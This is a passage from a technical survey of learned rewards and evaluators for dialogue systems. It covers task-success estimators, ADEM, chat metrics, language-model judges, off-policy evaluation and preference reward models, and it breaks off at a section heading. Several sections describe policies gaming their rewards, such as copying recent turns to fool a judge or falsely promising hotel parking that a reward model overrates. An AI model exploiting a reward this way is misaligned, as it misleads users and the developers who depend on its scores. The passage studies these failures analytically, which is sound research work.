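Leaving out the task makes the estimator easier to transfer, but two conversations with the same 16 features then get the same score, even if only one ends with the right booking. Suppose a guest asks for a hotel with parking, but the recogniser misrecognises the request with high confidence and the system books a hotel without parking in six smooth turns. The guest thanks the system and discovers the mistake on arrival. If the estimated quality is 5, the quality reward is 14, the same as for a correct booking. The hand-written reward would be 14 for the correct booking and −6 for this one.

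Policies trained on the quality reward still succeeded often, probably because mistakes usually affect the conversation. A simulated user with a stored goal can object to a wrong offer, which takes extra turns. The policy also had little room for error because it chose only among general actions such as requesting, confirming or informing. A language model that writes its own replies could tell the guest that the hotel has parking, whether or not it does, and the conversation would go more smoothly.

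Ultes and Maier (2021) limit their claim in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* to domains "that cover a similar task". In all the domains they tested, the user states some constraints and the system searches a database, unlike in casual chat.

Other estimators keep information about the task. *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* predicts satisfaction from how many of the user's requirements the system met and how important each was. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, predict success from the state tracker's record and both sides' dialogue acts. They acknowledge that this ties the estimator to one domain and one system, since a record with entries for food type and area has no entry for parking.

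*Multi-domain dialogue success classifiers for policy training* (2015) reformulated the inputs of a success estimator so that it could score domains it had never been trained on. Policies trained with it in a new domain did only slightly worse than policies trained with an estimator built for that domain, and the result held with paid users. The method is a compromise, since it can transfer and still estimate whether users got what they asked for, but according to Ultes and colleagues it requires developers to fix the maximum number of slots in advance.

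### A frozen discriminator and an unseen hotel domain

Li and colleagues left the task information in and relied on the domains having enough in common. Their frozen estimator, a discriminator, gives the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state–act pair came from a human dialogue. It doesn't take in the 392-entry dialogue state directly. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, first reduces the state to 64 numbers. The policy's reward adds the discriminator's verdict to the hand-written reward:

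$$r=r_{\text{hand}}+\log D(s,a)$$

The hand-written part, $r_{\text{hand}}$, is again 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 for each turn.

On MultiWOZ, with all domains included, a deep Q-network trained on the hand-written reward alone succeeded in 87.0% of dialogues and averaged 15.0 turns. Adding the learned reward term raised success to 98.5% and shortened the dialogues to 11.0 turns. Replacing the variational autoencoder with an ordinary one lowered success to 95.3%. The policy trained only on the hand-written reward also earned higher discriminator scores as it improved, which suggests that the discriminator had learned something related to success.

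To test transfer, Li and colleagues first changed how they represented acts. Originally, each of the 300 acts had its own code, so a request for a restaurant's price and one for a hotel's price were unrelated inputs. The new code had separate parts for the domain, the type of act and the slot, so the two requests differed only in the domain part. They trained the discriminator on restaurants, attractions, trains and buses, then used it to train a policy for hotels. They chose hotels partly because the parking, internet and stars slots occur in no other domain.

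The policy did better than one trained on the hand-written reward alone, but not as well as policies whose discriminator had been trained on all the domains. Li and colleagues published only learning curves for this experiment, not final success rates. They tested only with a simulated user.

The test was also much easier than the one Ultes and colleagues set, because the hand-written reward still checked the simulator's true goal. Human pairs received an average $D$ of about 0.74, which lowers the reward by 0.3. If the discriminator wrongly gave every turn of a good 11-turn hotel booking a $D$ of 0.1, the booking would lose another 22 points, but success would still be worth 120 points more than failure. The experiment therefore suggests that the learned term can help a policy learn in a new domain, but it doesn't show whether the term could identify a good hotel booking without the success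 check.

The weak points of Li and colleagues' discriminator are also harder to predict than those of the quality estimator, whose 16 features show that it will miss a wrong booking in any domain. The discriminator could in principle penalise a policy for ignoring a request, because its inputs include the user's latest act and the constraints so far. But if the request is for parking, the discriminator has no human examples to learn from, and its score depends on how the network happens to respond to an unfamiliar input. Training a hotel policy on $\log D$ plus a fixed bonus for finishing, whether or not the booking was right, would show how much of what the discriminator learned carried over.

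## Automatic evaluators of conversation applied to other corpora and other systems

The estimators in the last section score conversations that have a task, such as finding a hotel. Casual chat has no task outcome to check, and many replies to the same remark can be good, so researchers have trained evaluators to predict how people would rate a reply. They mostly use these evaluators to compare finished chatbots, but any function that scores replies can also serve as a reward.

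Researchers usually test an evaluator by correlating its scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, while Spearman correlation compares only their order.

### ADEM and the reversed replies

An early example is ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model), which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues presented in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017). Crowd workers rated how appropriate 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three chatbots and a group of people had supplied the replies. ADEM turns the conversation so far, a known good reply and the reply under test into vectors $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$, and computes

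$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\top}M\hat r+r^{\top}N\hat r-\alpha}{\beta}$$

Training fits the matrices $M$ and $N$ to the human ratings, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the initial scale. Roughly, a reply scores well if its vector points in the same direction as the vectors for the conversation and the good reply.

On test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with human ratings, compared with at most 0.147 for metrics that count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the four sources of replies, the correlation rose to 0.954.

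They also left each source out of training in turn and tested ADEM on the replies from that source. The correlation averaged 0.13, and for one chatbot it was 0.03. Part of this drop comes from the narrower test, because telling good sources from bad ones also raises ADEM's correlation on the full test set. But the narrower test is closer to how a reward is used, because a reward has to compare replies from the same policy.

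In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tried ADEM on another set of Twitter conversations, in which every original reply had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. They altered these replies or replaced them with a stock phrase.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Scored higher than the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64.4 |
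| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47.0 |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.7 |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 50.6 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.9 |

In the first row, the reply under test is identical to the known good reply that ADEM uses for comparison, and it still averages 2.75. A reply that repeats the conversation back to the user averages 3.03.

When the words of a reply are reversed, ADEM scores it higher than the original about half the time, so it would give a policy almost no reward for putting its words in order. It would also reward a policy for answering nearly everything with "fantastic! how are you?" Sai and colleagues object that nearly all the scores fall in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. This is a smaller problem, since a narrow range doesn't lower a correlation and a developer can rescale a reward.

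The formula partly explains this. For a fixed conversation and good reply, the score is linear in $\hat r$, so if two replies deserve a high score, any reply whose vector lies between theirs must get one too. "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out" and "I didn't finish my assignment" are both reasonable answers to an invitation to watch a film, but a reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs may make no sense.

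### From one kind of chat to another

Lowe and colleagues left transfer to other domains for later work. Later metrics stopped comparing replies with a known good one, and most learned to tell real replies from unsuitable ones in a single corpus. *MDD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2021) shows how poorly such metrics can transfer. GRADE, which was trained on everyday conversations, had a Spearman correlation of 0.533 with ratings of everyday chat, but only 0.217 with ratings of TopicalChat, in which people discuss facts from articles and other sources.

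Their own method starts with a teacher model trained on everyday conversations. Its training data give each of 11,429 contexts five good replies and five that share words or meaning with the conversation but don't fit it, all written by people, plus five random replies. The researchers then produced many more replies for conversations from four corpora by shuffling words, translating sentences into German and back, running chatbots, and replacing words with a language model's predictions. The teacher labelled these replies, and the researchers discarded examples labelled with less than 70% confidence. They trained a student model on 600,000 of the remaining examples. They also trained it to fill in hidden words and to make similar predictions for a reply and a slightly altered copy.

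| Ratings of | In the student's training corpora? | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | Yes | 0.501 | 0.579 |
| Chat between assigned personas | Yes | 0.528 | 0.621 |
| Discussion of facts | Yes | 0.218 | 0.520 |
| Talk about feelings | Yes | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Film dialogue | No | 0.383 | 0.537 |
| Twitter | No | 0.249 | 0.227 |

The student improved most on the discussion of facts, where its teacher was weakest. The teacher's labels alone raised the correlation to 0.373, and training to predict hidden words raised it to 0.484. Much of the gain therefore came from training on text from the new domain, which needs no ratings. Pooling the corpora without a teacher was less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues retrained three older metrics on all four corpora, one improved slightly and two got worse.

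The low figure for Twitter may reflect the difficulty of predicting these ratings rather than a failure of transfer. Even a rival metric trained on Twitter conversations reached only 0.301 there. As with user simulators, a harder task and a mismatch between training and test data both lower the score.

A year later, *PoE* (Panel of Experts; Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) combined one shared language model with five small adapters, one for each kind of chat. An adapter is a set of extra layers inserted between the model's own. Four of the adapters each learn from one of the corpora above, and the fifth learns from Reddit. PoE uses the matching adapter in a familiar domain and averages the scores from all five in a new one.

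The adapter-based metric's Spearman correlation averages 0.50 over eleven sets of ratings from its five training domains and 0.43 over five sets from other domains. A single network trained on the same data averages 0.49 and 0.40, so the adapters help only a little. Broader training data can help much more. USR, an older metric, originally averaged 0.21 on the five sets from other domains, and 0.37 after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on all five corpora.

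The gap between 0.50 and 0.43 is a poor measure of the effect of a new domain, because PoE's correlations on the unfamiliar sets range from 0.28 to 0.67. The easiest set is the film dialogue, where the replies were random samples. ConTurE, a set of 1,066 rated replies, most of them from recent chatbots, gives a better indication. The researchers fine-tuned a version of PoE on 5% of these ratings and used another 5% to decide when to stop. The correlation rose by more than 0.11. They tested on the whole set, including the ratings they had used, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, such a large gain from about 50 ratings shows that mismatch, and not just difficulty, had lowered the correlation. The mismatch may be in what was being judged as much as in the topic, since PoE was trained to judge whether a reply was appropriate and ConTurE's raters judged its overall quality.

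### Language models as judges

Developers now often prompt a general language model to grade conversations. *DRE* (2025) reports that most such judges correlate above 0.6 with human ratings on three sets of open-ended dialogue, while metrics based on shared words correlate below 0.4. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the test sets differ. *MEDAL* (2025) notes that most of the commonly used test sets predate language-model chatbots, and that even recent ones are mainly in English.

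Results from newer tests vary widely with what the judge has to decide. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations over several turns, judges checked replies against criteria that people had written for each case. They agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For agents that use software tools during a conversation, *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 on whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. The two verdicts are not interchangeable, since the rankings of agents by quality and by completion correlated at only 0.23.

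Therapy conversations are harder still for automatic judges. In *StoryMI* (2026), the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for how deeply a conversation explored its subject and 0.36 for whether it progressed. The correlations were close to zero for empathy, coherence, naturalness and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed with each other on adherence (kappa of 0.79), so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlation.

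Automatic judges can work well on conversations that include a second language. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 for one judge and 0.73 to 0.77 for another on 100 samples of bilingual conversation among several speakers. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work on Romanian telemedicine in which judges did badly until researchers optimised them for that setting.

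Automatic evaluators still have trouble with unfamiliar chatbots. In a 2025 competition for dialogue evaluators, every automatic metric favoured conversations with Mistral, a language model that people ranked much lower. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) gives this as the probable reason correlations fell so far between the development and test data. One entry, described in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025), was trained to predict ratings. Its correlations on validation data were 0.68 to 0.79 for relevance, lack of repetition, proactivity and curiosity, but all four dropped sharply on the test set.

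An evaluator's measured agreement with humans also depends on who did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so they weren't guessing, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

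Language-model judges have closed much of the older gap on ordinary chat and questions with clear criteria. The evidence is much weaker for specialised conversations, qualities such as empathy, and chatbots unlike those used to check the judge.

### Scoring a policy from other policies' conversations

A judge can only grade existing conversations, so developers normally have to let people or a simulator talk to a new policy to find out how well it would do. Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid this by estimating the new policy's performance from rated conversations that other policies have had.

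Suppose a system asks about parking in half of the logged hotel conversations, and 90% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. The logged success rate is 70%. To estimate the success rate of a new policy that would ask about parking in 90% of conversations, we weight the logged conversations with the question by 1.8 and those without it by 0.2. The estimate is 86%, assuming that the question causes the difference in success and the two groups are otherwise alike.

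ENIGMA, the method that Jiang, Dai and colleagues present in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021), does this for whole conversations. It estimates the value $\rho$ of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\rho(\pi)\propto\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\big[\zeta(s,a)\,r\big],\qquad \zeta(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{log}}(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the reply, $r$ is the human rating at the end, and $d$ is how often a pair of $s$ and $a$ occurs under the new policy or in the log. Because $d^{\pi}$ is unknown, ENIGMA looks for weights that are consistent from turn to turn, meaning that the weighted frequency of each point in a conversation matches how often the new policy's replies would lead there. A pretrained language model computes the weights, so ENIGMA can treat differently worded replies as similar.

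The log has to cover the replies the new policy gives. If the policy gives a reply that never occurs in the log, the denominator is zero and no weight can correct for it. If the reply is rare in the log, it gets a very large weight, so the result depends on a few ratings. Jiang and colleagues therefore couldn't rely on recordings of human ticket sellers, who almost always succeed, because such recordings contain few examples of how automated sellers fail.

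They had 20 people hold 2,400 conversations with 24 automated flight-ticket sellers, then estimated each seller's ratings from conversations with the other 23. The Pearson correlation with the true ratings averaged 0.96. Estimating the ratings from each seller's conversations with a trained simulated customer gave 0.73. Among the better sellers, which are harder to tell apart, the correlation was 0.89 with the human conversations and 0.37 with the simulated customer.

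For 29 casual chatbots, ENIGMA's correlation averaged 0.97 over ten kinds of rating, but many of these chatbots were near copies of one another. When the researchers removed the logged conversations in which every reply nearly matched what the chatbot under test would have said, the correlation fell to 0.65. Some of this fall may come from having less data, since using a random tenth of the log also lowered the correlation to 0.73.

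Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the kind of data that Jiang and colleagues avoided, the human conversations in MultiWOZ. The standard test on this corpus keeps the recorded user's turns and replaces the clerk's replies with the system's. The user then responds to things that the system never said. Lubis and colleagues instead train a critic, $Q(s,a)$, to estimate how likely the conversation is to succeed if the system gives reply $a$ at point $s$ and then continues with its own policy. Each update moves the estimate towards

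$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The current reply and the next state come from the recording. Only the next reply, $\pi(s_{t+1})$, comes from the system under test, so it always follows a real conversation. The final reward is 1 if the recorded conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed.

This also requires recordings of replies similar to the system's. If the system's reply is unlike anything a clerk wrote, no recording corrects the critic's estimate, which can become arbitrarily high. Lubis and colleagues reduce this risk by running the critic several times with random parts of the network switched off and keeping the lowest estimate. They also had paid users hold 400 conversations with each of four systems.

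| System | Standard corpus success (%) | Critic's estimate (%) | Success with a simulator (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2 | 52.45 | 83.3 | 90.75 |
| LAVA | 94.8 | 48.95 | 40.0 | 63.25 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4 | 51.76 | 45.3 | 63.00 |
| HDSA | 74.5 | 49.00 | 25.9 | 55.25 |

The correlation with the success rate among human users was −0.46 for the standard corpus test, 0.755 for the critic and 0.99 for the simulator. With only four systems, two unrelated measures would correlate as strongly as the critic did about a quarter of the time. The critic's estimates also span only 3.5 points, while the success rates with people span 35.5. One likely reason is that the critic learns only from states that human clerks reached. A system that misunderstands the first request soon ends up in a conversation unlike any in MultiWOZ, and the critic has no data on how well the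 system recovers.

### Ranking systems and training one

A metric can rank systems well while making many mistakes about individual replies, because the mistakes average out. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a language-model judge put four sets of image-search dialogues in the same order as people, but its scores for single dialogues correlated with human scores at 0.65. ADEM's 0.954 was also a correlation between averages. Reinforcement learning rewards individual replies or conversations and favours whichever ones the metric overrates.

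Sai and colleagues imitated this process by searching 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. The selected replies had an average ADEM score of 3.93, about 3.5 standard deviations above the original replies. People rated them 1.9 out of 5 on average, although the ratings should have been very high if ADEM's usual correlation with human ratings had held at that extreme.

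LAVA shows the same effect in a trained policy. Its developers used the standard corpus success rate as its reward, and it reached 94.8% on that measure, compared with 82.3% for the human clerks. With people, it succeeded 63.25% of the time. Lubis and colleagues trained a related system, LAVA+PLAS, on the critic's estimates instead. This raised its average success with the simulator from 31.9% to 39.4%, but the best version did no better with people than LAVA had. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it gives no sign that the critic's higher correlation made it a better reward.

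Checking a judge beforehand doesn't prevent policies from exploiting it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small judge's scores for 100 samples correlated at more than 0.5 with those of a much stronger model on two criteria, but policies still learned to exploit the judge by copying recent turns.

Off-policy evaluation has the same weakness, and its size can be calculated. Suppose 1% of 2,400 logged conversations contain a certain offer, and training leads the policy to make that offer every time. The weight on each of those conversations rises to 100, and the estimate depends entirely on 24 ratings. To keep it reliable, developers would have to collect new ratings as the policy changes, an expense they had hoped to avoid.

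## Preference reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

In a chat assistant, the policy is a language model that can write any response to any prompt. Its reward model has learned from pairs of responses to a limited set of prompts, so the prompts, the responses or both may be unfamiliar when it is used. Researchers usually measure the resulting errors by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred, with 50% expected from random guessing.

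### Translating the prompt or the response

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, studied a reward model from the OpenAssistant project using a collection of human choices between two summaries (the responses) of the same text (the prompt). They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German and kept the original human choices.

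They also measured calibration. The difference between two scores implies a probability that the higher-scoring response is better. When that probability is 80%, a well-calibrated reward model is right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between the implied probability and the actual accuracy.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.53 |
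| Translated | English | 70.29 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.69 | 20.03 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts. Some of the loss may come from poor translations that made the summary people preferred worse, rather than from the reward model.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Confidence also fell after heavy changes, and the model was then better calibrated than on the original text. Slightly unfamiliar responses are more worrying for training, because a policy changes gradually and will produce them first.

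Garbling the prompts did much less harm. Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the reward model scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarised. Such a reward model could score a well-written reply about the wrong hotel higher than a plain one that found the guest a room with parking.

The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the overall level of the two scores. This test could tell an ordinary example from one with translated responses 72.8% of the time, and from one with a translated prompt 63.1% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. The results may be weak partly because training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, as Zhao showed, and leaves their overall level free.

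### Rewards implied by a trained policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). It trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely relative to the original model. The result implies a reward:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

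Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. A response that training has made ten times as likely gets a reward of $2.3\beta$.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with ordinary, explicit reward models. They trained both kinds on one preference dataset at a time, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case.

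The explicit model also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the responses, using a different language model to write them. They then used each reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO training. When they compared the resulting assistants with GPT-4, the win rate had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

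### When the best response depends on the request

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what the user asked for. The benchmark has 1,097 sets, each built from one prompt about chat, writing, reasoning or safety. Language models wrote four responses to each prompt, which differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each meant to make a different response the best one. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

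On this benchmark, a reward model does no better than chance if it scores only how good a response is in general. Such a model ranks the four responses in the same order for every prompt. It gets all three comparisons correct when the right answer is the response it ranks first, two when it is the second, one when it is the third and none when it is the last. That makes 6 correct comparisons out of 12, or 50%, and the model picks the best response 25% of the time.

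The most accurate of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 69.97% of the pairs right. A model that followed the request in 40% of comparisons and used a fixed ranking for the rest would get the same result. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank the responses, picked the best of four most often, at 49.27%. But it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. All 24 models have open weights, and stronger proprietary models might do better.

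Zhou and Li also found a gap between explicit and implicit rewards. Of two models built on the same base, the explicit reward model scored 62.7% and the implicit one, trained with DPO, scored 55.4%.

The Skywork model scored about 73% on chat and safety but 65.9% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations leave less room for differences in style, which makes the responses harder to tell apart. They kept only correct responses to the reasoning questions, so these results don't measure whether reward models can spot mistakes. The safety questions sound dangerous but are harmless, so the safety score doesn't measure how well reward models judge harmful requests.

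Some of the errors may come from the benchmark. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people checked only a random fifth of the sets.

### Moving between code, mathematics and chat

Reward models can transfer better when the test measures correctness. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small changes in content, it scored 83.0% on chat and 79.9% on mathematics, compared with 80.6% and 75.0% for the reward model SkyworkRM-8B. Learning to find errors in code may help with finding errors elsewhere, but it wouldn't obviously help with RMGAP, where a response can be entirely correct and still not be what the user wanted.

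Even reward models that judge correctness can do worse on unfamiliar subjects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to check each step of a mathematical solution. It also worked in physics and chemistry, but did much worse in psychology and history. The survey suggests that reward models transfer better when they write a critique before giving a verdict. In one comparison on unfamiliar physics questions, choosing among 32 answers with such a model gave about 73% correct, compared with about 64% for a model that only produced a score.

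A developer may not need the reward model to transfer to other subjects if the policy's improvement does. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a reward model that only had to score chat, improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with gains on open-ended tasks levelling off when the reward came from an answer checker.

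### A reward model in place of human judges

Training a policy can make its responses unfamiliar to the reward model even if the prompts stay the same. Tracking this with people would require new ratings at every stage, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies for the proxy score and checked the results with the gold model. Since the gold score counts as the truth in this experiment, they could measure the proxy's errors at any point.

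They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

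The KL divergence from the initial policy is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the improvement in gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score rises by 1.25 by $d=2.5$, then falls back to its starting value at $d=5$, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

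Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, a response that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy will on average be only 1 point above the mean on the gold score. But this noise only slows the improvement in the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the responses become less familiar. Gao and colleagues think this happens when a feature that correlated with quality in the training data,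 such as length, no longer does at extreme values.

### What the KL penalty does

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The policy that maximises this is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score than one trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

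The penalty can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose that in one in 1,000 replies, an assistant claims without checking that a hotel room has parking. If training makes the assistant do this every time and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is 0.69 points, so the change raises the penalized reward if the reward model overrates these replies by more than that. Switching to an equally rare but helpful kind of reply would incur the same penalty.

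A KL limit that is safe for one method may also be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement.

### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

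Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of preference comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and another tenfold increase adds only 9%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but both fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

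Their explanation treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and a policy that may move by a KL divergence of $K$ can do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain can't exceed

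$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further can't raise this limit. The formula explains why gains level off, but a decline also requires a reward model that makes systematic mistakes. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they didn't check the result for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

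Gold-model experiments may also understate the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that different reward models tend to share errors, so a proxy may agree with the gold model where people would disagree with both. The experiments also leave out human annotators' mistakes. There is some evidence of the problem outside gold-model experiments. Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy, whose reward model was based on psychologists' choices, also improved on a separate benchmark and then got worse.

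One remedy is to collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, much as GDPL updates its estimator. If the policy covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold score rises by an extra $\beta d\log k$. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages. Combining several reward models also reduces overoptimisation, but Liu and colleagues report that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

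### Why average accuracy says little about training

An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy, as the parking example shows. Suppose the model scores any unchecked promise of parking above every honest reply, and such promises make up one in 1,000 replies. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling will choose an unchecked promise 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 sampling will choose one 99% of the time.

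Reinforcement learning also favours the responses that the reward model overrates most. If $\hat r$ is the true reward plus an error $e$, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies a response's probability by an extra $\exp(e/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, overrating a response by half a point makes it 148 times as likely relative to one that the reward model scores correctly. Accuracy doesn't account for this effect because it gives every test pair the same weight.

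This helps explain why benchmark results can be misleading. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy on several sets of preference pairs, including the original RewardBench, had a rank correlation between −0.4 and 0.4 with success at best-of-$n$ selection. RewardBench 2 predicts that success much better, but success at reinforcement learning also depends on which policy the reward model is paired with.

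Razin and colleagues give one reason for this dependence. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's likely responses but give another's nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In some of their experiments, a proxy reward with a higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward.

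A test of a reward model for reinforcement learning therefore has to use the policy's own responses, including atypical ones. Developers could have people judge the responses that score highest after optimisation, much as Sai and colleagues searched for the tweets that ADEM scored highest.

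## Reward models that favour length, formatting and agreement

Gao and colleagues gave length as an example of a feature that can make a reward model misleading under heavy optimisation. Later experiments have traced several such features from annotators' choices to the reward model, and sometimes to the policy.

### How length gets into a reward model

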